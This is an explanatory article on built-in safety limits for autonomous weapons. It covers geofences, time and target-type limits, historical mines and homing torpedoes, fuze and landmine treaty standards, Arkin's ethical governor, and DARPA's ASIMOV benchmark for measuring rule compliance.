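# Built-in safety constraints on autonomous military robots: design, certification and buyer acceptance

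## What is a built-in constraint on an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that designers have restricted the type of target for most existing systems. Such a restriction is a built-in constraint if the weapon's own hardware or software enforces it, instead of leaving it only to orders, training or a contract.

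Autonomous weapons need limits because they fire when something in their surroundings matches a target profile, a stored description in terms their sensors can measure, such as heat, speed, a radar signal or a shape in an image. A soldier with a rifle picks the target, place and moment, but the people who configure and switch on an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know what it will hit, where or when, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A weapon that can fire only at warships, within one stretch of sea and for the next hour can still surprise its users, but in fewer ways.

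### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, arguably fits it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. One example is a ship's defensive battery that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor at a console can halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to that aircraft.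 A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

The semi-autonomous label is a poor guide to what is built into a weapon. The Department of Defense applies it to some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile is confined to the pilot's chosen target largely by procedure, with crews launching at a place and time that make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's view. Drones can raise the same problem. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having a supervising operator who can step in, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. According to Just Security, some weapons that could operate with full autonomy are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A drone can carry the same label whether its software enforces the permission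 step or only its manual requires it.

Governments also use competing definitions. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the class covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A draft from earlier in 2025 had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks, describes delegates arguing at length over the missing "identify", and *Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair later restored it. The wording matters because, if a weapon must perform all three functions to count, one whose targets a human has identified in advance may fall outside the class and any rules that states attach to it. The American text does without "identify" by defining selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

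None of the UN wording is final. The UN's disarmament office lists a newer version from June 2026 (UNODA, 2026). In November 2026, the states in the talks gave themselves two more years to develop rules, but did not settle whether the rules will be binding (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

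### Limits in the machine and limits on paper

The example below is an imaginary robot, a tracked vehicle the size of a small car, with a camera, a heat sensor, a radio and a launcher that holds four anti-tank rockets. An army has bought it to patrol a valley at night and attack enemy armoured vehicles that approach a supply depot. A river marks the edge of the patrol area, and a village lies on the far bank.

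A geofence is a boundary in coordinates that constrains the robot itself. When the robot reaches it, software stops the tracks or blocks the firing circuit. Other ways of keeping the robot out of the village rely on people. A commander can order the crew not to send it across the river, instructors can train every crew to check the planned route against a map, and the manufacturer can insist on a contract that bars the army from using the robot near homes. A tired or disobedient crew can still drive the robot over the bridge despite these measures.

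In their 2020 study, Boulanin and colleagues distinguish limits that designers program into a weapon from limits that users impose directly, for instance by fixing the weapon in place or switching it on only for a short time. In practice many limits combine the two. The designer builds in a geofence, for example, and the crew enters its coordinates. If the crew enters them wrongly, the robot will enforce the wrong boundary. If the crew can widen the boundary with a few taps on a screen, the geofence is hardly a stronger constraint than an order.

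Designers can add anti-tamper measures, which make it hard for unauthorised people to inspect or change the hardware or software. They can also make the constraint a hard limit, which the machine's own decision-making cannot override, whatever its goal. The army's technicians may still have the tools and authority to remove the limit.

### What a limit restricts and where it sits

Designers can restrict where a weapon moves or fires, how long it operates, what type of target it attacks and how many attacks it makes. They can also require human permission before each attack and provide a way to stop the weapon once it is running. The machine needs much more information to enforce some of these restrictions than others. A cap on attacks may need none, because a robot loaded with two rockets cannot fire a third. A time limit needs a clock. A geofence needs a reliable position, and an enemy can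 falsify satellite signals. A limit on target type is much harder to enforce, because it needs sensors and software that can recognise the target. Permission and remote stopping need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the prospect of jamming increases the need for other controls, such as restrictions on target type and fail-safe mechanisms.

The same restriction can also be built into different parts of the machine. A mechanical interlock is a physical device that prevents an action until some condition holds, such as a pin that keeps a firing circuit open. A fixed software rule is an instruction written by an engineer, such as "do not fire if the target is outside the boundary". A separate monitor is a small program, preferably on its own processor, that checks the main software and overrides it before it breaks a limit. This design is known as run-time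 assurance. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier trained on many thousands of pictures of vehicles.

Anyone can inspect a steel pin, a programmer can read a rule, and a monitor can be checked if it is small. A classifier is harder to check because no line of its code states what it will treat as a tank. Boulanin and colleagues describe machine-learning software of this kind as in effect a "black box". They add that rule-based weapons are also hard to predict, because the result of following a rule depends on what is nearby. Designers cannot rely on physical limits alone, because a pin cannot tell a tank from a tractor and the limits that matter most to civilians often depend on that kind of distinction. A classifier can supply information to a hard limit, but it cannot serve as one because it is part of the machine's decision-making.

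### One patrol

Before midnight the crew loads two rockets instead of four, draws the boundary along the near bank of the river and sets a timer for four hours. A steel pin holds the firing circuit open until a soldier removes the pin at the depot gate. Metal stops on the mount keep the launcher from turning far enough to point back at the depot.

An hour into the patrol, the heat sensor picks up a large vehicle on the far bank. A fixed rule compares the vehicle's position with the boundary and blocks an attack. It would do the same if the vehicle were an enemy tank taking aim. Then the satellite signal fails, so the rule has no position to compare. The designers had to decide in advance what the robot would do in that case, and they chose to treat an unknown position as forbidden ground.

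At two o'clock a farmer's tracked excavator appears on the near bank. The image classifier labels it an armoured carrier with a score of 0.93, and a fixed rule allows attacks on armoured vehicles that score above 0.90. The rule works as written, but the label is wrong. The robot still needs permission to attack, so it transmits a picture to the operator, who notices the digging arm and refuses. This step only helps if she looks properly. If the operator only rubber-stamps the machine's choice, Boulanin and colleagues argue, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one masquerading as remote-controlled. The designers also had to decide what the robot does when no answer comes. It remains semi-autonomous if it abandons the attack, but if it goes ahead, it becomes an autonomous weapon for as long as the radio is down.

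Later a real enemy carrier comes up the valley, and the operator approves an attack. The main software picks a firing position from which a rocket that missed would land in the village. A separate monitor, which receives only the robot's position, the launcher's direction and a map of forbidden ground, cuts power to the launcher until the robot has moved. The first rocket disables the carrier. Its crew climbs out with raised hands, and the operator presses stop before the second launch.

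An operator's command to stop takes time to reach the robot. Boulanin and colleagues estimate the delay at milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link. If the radio is jammed, the command would not arrive at all, so a cautious designer makes the robot stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. This protects a crew that is surrendering, but it also lets the enemy easily stop the robot by jamming the signal.

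At four o'clock the timer disarms the launcher and the robot drives home. Other designs might halt on the spot, or destroy themselves.

### Duties, mistakes and evidence

These limits are based on duties that the law of war places on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack oblige them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

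If the robot had fired at the excavator, that would have been an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. An unintended engagement can happen even when no part of the robot is broken. It also differs from an unlawful attack, since a commander may intend an attack that the law forbids, and the robot may carry it out as intended.

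Engineers look for such mistakes beforehand through verification, which tests whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether the specification fits the real task. To verify the geofence, testers repeatedly drive the robot at the line with good and bad position data and measure where it stops. A rule to attack tracked vehicles with hot engines might pass every verification test but fail validation for a valley where farmers use tracked excavators at night.

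Certification comes afterwards, when an authorised body formally decides that the evidence is good enough for someone to test, field or use the system. Night patrols in an empty valley would provide little evidence of how the robot would behave in a market town, or of how it would behave after engineers had retrained its classifier.

"Good enough" allows some risk. The Department of Defense asks for unintended engagements to be reduced to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. It expressly does not ask for the lowest possible risk. A weapon could reach that level by never attacking, which would satisfy nearby civilians, but no army would buy it.

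Every limit on the robot can be judged by the same three tests. The first is whether it works in mud and under jamming, against an enemy who has studied it. The second is whether anyone can show that it works before the fighting starts. The third is whether the buyer will keep it once crews notice that, for example, a boundary along a river also protects enemy tanks on the other side.

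## How do fielded weapons limit where, when and what they attack?

Navies used weapons that exploded without a human decision long before computers existed. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whether the ship is a battleship or a ferry, so its designers could limit only where and for how long it stayed dangerous. Later weapons carry sonar, radar and stored target signatures, but many of their limits still depend on a clock, a pressure gauge or a compass.

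### Mines that must become harmless

The delegates at The Hague in 1907 wanted to protect peaceful shipping but could not ban contact mines outright, according to the preamble to their Convention VIII, published by the U.S. State Department. They instead restricted how states could build them. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stopped controlling it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it had missed.

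The convention left the mechanism to engineers. A drifting mine can carry a clock, or a plug that dissolves in seawater and lets the casing flood. A moored mine can carry a switch that the cable's tension holds closed. If the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch. A torpedo can flood and sink when its engine stops. The one-hour rule also limits distance, since a mine in a two-knot current drifts two nautical miles before it becomes harmless.

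Other articles depend on people to carry them out. Governments that stop watching a minefield must warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. Governments also may not lay mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". No mechanism could enforce that rule, because it concerns intentions.

The convention had large gaps. States without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the rules applied only if every state in a war had joined. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also covers only contact mines, so it leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The article nonetheless finds that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

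### Fido's ceiling

In May 1943 a US Navy aircraft sank a German submarine with a new torpedo, the Mark 24 "Fido", which steered itself towards the sound of propellers. It could also have homed on Allied escort ships, which were often close to the submarines they hunted, so its designers set a minimum depth for its attacks. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains how this limit worked.

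Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat around the middle of the torpedo. Its body blocked sound from the far side, so the hydrophone nearer the target produced the stronger signal, and a circuit turned the rudder that way. A matching circuit steered the torpedo up and down, using the hydrophones, a pendulum that sensed pitch and a hydrostat that measured depth by water pressure. Until the hydrophones picked up a strong enough sound, the torpedo held a fixed depth and, according to a separate Naval Submarine League article, searched in a preset circle. If it then climbed above a depth of about 40 feet while chasing a sound, the hydrostat and pendulum took over the vertical steering again and kept it from reaching the surface.

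The ceiling ruled out every target on the surface, including surfaced German submarines. For the Mark 27, a version that submarines fired at enemy escorts, designers replaced the ceiling switch with a floor switch so that the torpedo would not dive back at the submarine that had launched it.

In addition to relying on the ceiling, Allied commanders barred their aircraft from dropping homing torpedoes while working with surface ships hunting submarines. Incidents still happened. In one, a homing torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British escort carrier.

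Later designs let crews choose the depth limit. A US military specification published by eMilSpec describes a control panel that sets a ceiling for the Mark 46 torpedo and a floor for the Mark 44. If someone tries to set both at once, the depth control gets no power. This prevents contradictory settings, but a crew can still set the wrong depth.

The US Navy applied the same idea to a mine in 1979. CAPTOR held a torpedo and was anchored in deep water, and its sonar ignored surface ships and responded only to submarines. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, the risk of an unintended engagement was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. Much of the safety therefore came from where the mines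 were laid and from the charts that friendly crews carried.

### Torpedoes that turn back

A torpedo with a jammed rudder can run in a circle and hit the ship that fired it. The danger is greatest in angled firing, when the torpedo leaves the tube in one direction and then turns onto its course. *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes*, a patent that the American inventor Elmer Sperry filed in 1916 and received in 1922, proposes a device to stop the engine before the torpedo can circle back to the ship.

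Sperry's torpedo stops its own engine if it turns too far off course. It has one gyroscope for steering and a second that serves as a check. The second gyroscope keeps pointing the same way while the torpedo turns around it. It carries an electrical contact with an insulated gap, and a small brush rests in the gap while the torpedo is near its course. If the torpedo turns too far, the brush slides onto the contact, and current flows to a magnet that breaks the main circuit. This cuts the current to another magnet, which has been holding the throttle open against a spring, and the spring closes the throttle.

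The throttle needs current to stay open, so a dead generator also stops the torpedo. Sperry added a stop that blocks the safety device until the engine has made a set number of revolutions, which allows for angled firing. In modern terms, his design is a mechanical form of run-time assurance. The checking gyroscope is not fully independent, however, because a gear passes it the same course setting that the steering uses, so it cannot detect a course that the crew set wrongly.

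A patent does not prove that any navy installed the device, and circling torpedoes were still a danger a generation later. In October 1944 the submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese transport. The torpedo curved left at once and struck Tang near the stern about 20 seconds later. The U.S. Navy's official damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, records that the captain and eight others survived.

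Tang's torpedo had a safety mechanism meant to keep the warhead inert until it was far enough from the submarine. As the torpedo moved forward, the water turned a small impeller, which drove gears that armed the exploder after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. But the impeller measured distance travelled through the water, not distance from the submarine. At its rated speed of 29 knots, the torpedo would have covered about 325 yards in 20 seconds, so it was fully armed when it came back.

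The submarine USS Tullibee sank in March 1944 when one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. The naval weapons site NavWeaps reports that the specification for a later torpedo, the Mark 35, included a feature to keep it from turning back on the launching vessel, as well as upper and lower limits on the depth at which it searched.

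### Two locks on a fuze

A fuze sets off a warhead, but only once it has been armed. The US design standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents accidental arming and is released by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, for example, the shock of firing can release one and the shell's rapid spin the other. A shell that falls off a truck receives a shock but does not spin, so it does not arm.

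The standard also requires that the munition not arm until it reaches a safe separation distance, beyond which an explosion does not pose an unacceptable risk to the launcher and its crew. Before the arming sequence begins, the safety system may fail no more than once in a million cases.

Two moderately reliable locks can reach that figure together. If each fails once in a thousand cases, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million cases. The calculation does not hold if heat or corrosion can defeat both locks at once.

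### One mine in a thousand

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets similar numerical requirements for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance, and for those that soldiers place by hand outside marked areas. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines for its members, so these requirements matter mainly to states outside it.

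Each mine needs a self-destruction mechanism and a back-up that deactivates the mine when an essential component, such as a battery, permanently runs out. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines. Up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120. If 1,000 remain, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, so it can fail in at most 1 case in 100. This assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently and that no mine self-destructs between day 30 and day 120. If only 5% of mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in up to 2 cases in 100.

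If the two mechanisms fail independently, testers also need far fewer trials to check the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 1 mine in 1,000 stays live would take about 3,000 trials with no live mines. Showing that the back-up fails no more than once in 100 cases would take only about 300. But if 1 mine in 200 has a manufacturing fault that disables both mechanisms, each mechanism could still meet its own target in separate tests while at least 5 mines in every 1,000 stayed live, five times the limit.

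A battery that runs down is a good back-up to a mine's timer because it still drains if the timer stalls, and if it dies early, the mine becomes safe sooner. The protocol also forbids anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with a mine, if they can still work after the mine has gone dead.

Armies can avoid the self-destruction rules for hand-placed mines by fencing and marking the area, watching it and clearing the mines before they leave. The protocol sets no failure-rate limits for scattered anti-vehicle mines and requires self-destruction or neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". States could also defer the numerical rules for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. It entered into force in December 1998 and now has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' status page for *Protocol II, as amended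 on 3 May 1996*.

### Counting and weighing bomblets

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, known as submunitions. The GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from a demining centre in Geneva, reprints the treaty. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon from the ban if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
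- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check the number and weight of the submunitions with simple tools. The article also requires the two electronic features but, unlike the mine protocol, sets no limit on how often they may fail. An unreliable timer could therefore satisfy the wording, although the stated aim is to avoid the risks from unexploded submunitions. The single-target condition requires a sensor that can detect an object, but does not require the object to be military.

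The American CBU-105 shows that a weapon must meet every condition to be exempt. According to CNAS, the bomb releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle. Its sensors are far more selective than those of an ordinary cluster bomb, but it carries too many warheads to qualify.

### Ship and air defence

Missile defence systems often have an automatic mode because a large raid can overwhelm their crews. CNAS cites the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, both in service since the 1980s. Operators supervise both systems in automatic mode and can quickly take back control. CNAS considers this especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

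An operating mode limits the weapon only while the crew keeps it selected. Other limits can stay active within the automatic mode. A defence radar measures an object's bearing, range and closing speed. These measurements are enough to enforce a fire sector, which confines attacks to certain directions, and to ignore anything slow or moving away. Such rules exclude a fishing boat or a departing airliner, but not a friendly jet flying fast and straight towards its own carrier. To spare the jet, the system needs an identification signal from it or an operator who knows it is coming.

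Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the record of two defensive systems points to a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, friendly fire, premature attacks and unintended escalation. The systems are Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles, and a related system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells.

### Weapons that search an area

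A loitering munition flies over an area searching for targets. Its main limits are the search area, the time it may spend there and a library of approved targets. According to CNAS, the weapon does not start an attack on an object that matches nothing in the library.

The US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the early 1980s. The longer the missile flew, the larger the area it might have to search. The crew fired it towards a ship's estimated position, and if it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. If the missile took half an hour to arrive, a ship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of that position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. Doubling the flight time would make the circle four times as large, with more room for ships other than the target. The Navy never used the missile in combat and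 later retired it.

A smaller weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. Its fuel set only a loose time limit on the search, because a shorter flight left more fuel to search a larger area.

A larger search area increases the risk of error because it is likely to contain more objects that the weapon could mistake for a target. For example, if an area contains 62 trucks, one per square mile, and no launchers, and the software mistakes 1 truck in 100 for a launcher, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁶², or about 46%, assuming the errors are independent. Halving the area cuts the chance to about 27% with the same software, because there are only 31 trucks to misidentify.

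LOCAAS passed its tests, but the US military never fielded it. Defence leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially in longer missions and larger areas. Under the 2012 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that could not finish an engagement within the time its commander intended had to break it off or get operator input before continuing. A data link would have let an operator provide that input to LOCAAS, but CNAS notes that it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

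CNAS cites the decision as evidence that the US military will give up a promising weapon when the risk is too high. The decision is also evidence that a buyer may reject a weapon even when it has a search area, a fuel limit and a target library.

### No-fire zones on gun mounts

A remote gun mount lets soldiers aim and fire from inside a vehicle. The mount must measure the barrel's direction to aim, so adding a no-fire zone is simple. Software compares that direction with a list of forbidden angles and breaks the firing circuit when the barrel points at one of them. This can stop a crew from shooting through its own antenna or hitting a colleague standing in a hatch.

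Such a zone turns with the vehicle, so it protects the antenna but not a village. To protect the village, the software also needs the vehicle's position and heading. At one kilometre, a two-degree heading error shifts the edge of the protected area by about 35 metres.

American guidance on unmanned systems is looser than the fuze standard. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) offers recommendations and does not prescribe particular solutions. Under the guide, a programme that departs from a recommendation should record its engineering reasons, and the official responsible for accepting risk should approve the risk that results.

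### What the machine has to recognise

The target library is the only limit in the table below that requires the weapon to recognise an object. The last column gives, for each limit, a mistake it would not prevent.

| Limit | What the weapon measures | A mistake it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour limit on a drifting mine | Time | A ferry hits the mine after 40 minutes |
| Self-destruction of a land mine | Time | A farmer steps on the mine in the first week |
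| Fido's ceiling | Depth | The torpedo attacks a friendly submarine |
| Sperry's engine stop | Direction of travel | The torpedo runs straight at the wrong ship |
| Arming by impeller | Distance travelled | The torpedo circles back after arming |
| Search area | Position | The weapon attacks a civilian truck inside the area |
| Minimum closing speed | Speed | The gun fires at a friendly jet |
| Target library | Match with a stored signature | The weapon attacks a civilian vehicle that resembles a launcher |

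A simple measurement protects bystanders only if it distinguishes them from targets. A depth limit worked for the Fido torpedo because almost anything with a propeller 40 feet down in 1943 was a submarine. On land, an ambulance and an armoured carrier can use the same road at the same speed, with equally hot engines.

Some recognition tasks are much easier than telling those two vehicles apart. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, writes that early autonomous weapons responded to signals such as the radio emissions of specific targets and were built for narrowly defined situations. A weapon that hunts radars can compare an incoming signal with a short list of known types. A match is good evidence that an enemy radar is transmitting, but it does not show who is near the antenna.

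## Can the laws of war be written into a robot's software?

An attack on a correctly recognised enemy radar can still be unlawful, for example if a crowded clinic stands beside the antenna. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build a check for lawfulness into software. The US Army Research Office funded the project, which also included an opinion survey on lethal robots. The project's web page, Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience" for a robot.

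The main result was the ethical governor, a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin's team named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe speeds, and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The governor checks proposed responses but does not pick targets. If a response belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means the robot continues its mission without firing. The planning software can then look for another course of action, and the operator learns which rule blocked the attack.

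### Prohibitions and obligations

The governor's rules, called constraints, are either prohibitions, which forbid an attack, or obligations, which require one. Some prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and where they may use force on a particular mission. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. One in the prototype required the robot to engage enemy convoys.

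The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and obligations O₁ to Oₘ, the rule is:

permission = not (F₁ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or … or Oₘ)

The software blocks any attack that the law merely allows, and a robot with no obligations loaded can never fire. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion report by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, defends this strictness because it helps to show who is responsible. An operator must accept every obligation before the mission, so a named person has agreed to each kind of attack.

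Each constraint has a plain-language description, a note of its origin, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. The formula for cultural property is true when the robot has identified its target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark. This condition is broader than the legal text attached to it, which forbids attacks on the landmark itself. Someone also has to decide how many metres count as "near".

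The governor relies on other software to turn sensor readings, maps and mission data into short assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". If the robot fails to recognise a tank, it holds its fire. But if the map omits a clinic, the hospital prohibition is not triggered, and the attack can go ahead. A more cautious designer could require a positive assertion that no clinic is nearby, just as the patrol robot in the first section treated an unknown position as forbidden ground, but a robot with this requirement might almost never fire in a town.

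### The governor's steps

The governor goes through the same checks, in the same order, each time the robot proposes an attack:

1. **Authority.** The process runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. **Identification.** The robot's perception software gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. The certainty must pass a threshold that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
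3. **Prohibitions.** A single prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. **Obligations.** If no obligation applies, the robot does not fire.
5. **Collateral damage.** The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to everything else.
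6. **Attack and report.** If the search succeeds, the robot attacks and reports its status.

The fifth step starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program goes through the possible release positions, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. It keeps the position with the least harm and checks that harm against a table, which lists the most collateral damage allowed for each level of military necessity from 1 to 5. The limit is none for level 1, low for level 2, medium for levels 3 and 4, and high for level 5. If the harm is too great, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

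The search stops at the first weapon that passes. It finds the least harmful place to release that weapon, but it could miss a smaller missile that might have killed fewer civilians. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so a military lawyer could object to the order of the search even if every number in it were right.

### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's main software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

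In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. It was based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor received assertions that the drone had identified the target and that the target was inside a kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The landmark prohibition applied, so the governor blocked the attack.

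In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The rules of engagement required an attack on the convoy, and no prohibition ruled it out. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and chose one for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Because the team had rated targets in the area at level 2, their category of "low" collateral damage could include the taxi driver's death.

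Both scenarios assumed that the drone could identify what it was looking at. The team acknowledged that this was a major assumption and expected technology to make it true eventually. They also invented the weapon effects and the values in the collateral-damage table for the demonstration.

The simulations show that a program can apply its rules to facts that people supply. The team did not test the governor with real cameras, on an armed aircraft or against an enemy trying to deceive it. Neither scenario included a mistaken identification or a hospital missing from the map, and nobody compared the governor's choices with those of soldiers or military lawyers. The excavator that the patrol robot classified with high confidence as an armoured carrier would also have passed the governor's identification step.

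### Who can overrule it

An operator can stop an attack at once from the console. Arkin and his co-authors propose a two-key procedure for permitting an attack that the governor has forbidden. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, each send a coded authorisation. The operator must first read an explanation of every violated constraint and tick it off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors add that it may be wise to leave out this kind of override, so that the robot can err only on the side of not firing.

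The override logic they give is flawed because it combines the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack, and the operator uses the override to stop it and leaves the override on. If the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws its permission, the override reverses that too, and the weapon is free to fire. Engineers could avoid this by making "stop" and "permit" separate commands, with "stop" always taking priority.

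The army that owns the robot can override the governor with two keys, but the robot's own software cannot. Arkin's design also requires two keys to change the stored laws of war, which would hinder a lone saboteur but not a government that held both. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, who study robot ethics, have warned more generally that people can reconfigure an ethical layer for harmful ends.

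### The responsibility advisor

A second program, the responsibility advisor, runs before the mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, then chooses from missions that a commander has already approved. The advisor shows each obligation in plain language, then related cases from the news, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts them one by one and types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

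The advisor is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that someone must be responsible for a war crime and that it would be unjust to blame the commander for what a fully autonomous robot did. Arkin and his co-authors answer that responsibility becomes clear if people accept it openly at every stage. A signature establishes who took the risk, but it does not help the signer foresee that the robot will mistake an excavator for an armoured carrier, so Sparrow's objection about fairness still applies.

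Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, points out that operators cannot predict what machines that learn will do. Arkin and colleagues respond by keeping opaque machine learning out of the governor and the advisor. One component can adjust the constraints based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator has to be told. This answers Matthias's objection for the rules, but not for a learned image classifier, which would be outside the governor and supply the facts it uses.

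In the only test they report, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two missions, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Later experiments would need to test whether real operators would read them, or follow the law more closely as a result.

### Limits inside the mission order

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California put the limits into the mission order, rather than giving the robot a program that reasons about law during the mission. They write the order in a form that a computer can check beforehand.

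Such an order is a set of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, such as a lost radio link, and the order specifies what the robot does next in each case. The goals also have constraints. For the patrol robot, the first goal might be to reach the near bank without crossing the river, and the second to search the bank for armoured vehicles. If the search succeeds, the next goal is to ask a human for permission to attack, and the robot goes home if permission does not come.

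Because the order is finite, people can trace every route through it before launch. Four goals in a row with three outcomes each give at most 3⁴, or 81, combinations, and software can check that none of them leads to an attack without permission. A commander can also read the order, which resembles those officers already write for crews. The drawback is that when the robot meets something the order does not cover, it can only end the mission or fall back on a general instruction.

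Checking the order also cannot prove that the robot has identified its target correctly, which is the hardest problem. "Search succeeded" means only that a sensor and a classifier reported an armoured vehicle, and that report may be wrong.

### Measuring obedience

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has tried to measure how well autonomous weapons follow rules like these. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, asked contractors for a benchmark, not for a weapon or the software to control one. Contractors were to break the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) down into behaviour that testers can measure in simulation. DARPA chose lethal weapons because it considered them the most demanding case.

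The programme had two 12-month phases. A benchmark had to measure 80% of test scenarios correctly by the end of the first phase and 95% by the end of the second. When testers made small changes to a scenario, it had to return the right score in 68% of trials by the end of the first phase and 95% by the end of the second. These targets apply only to the benchmark's accuracy, so a weapon could attack civilians in every scenario and the benchmark would still meet them if it recorded the attacks correctly.

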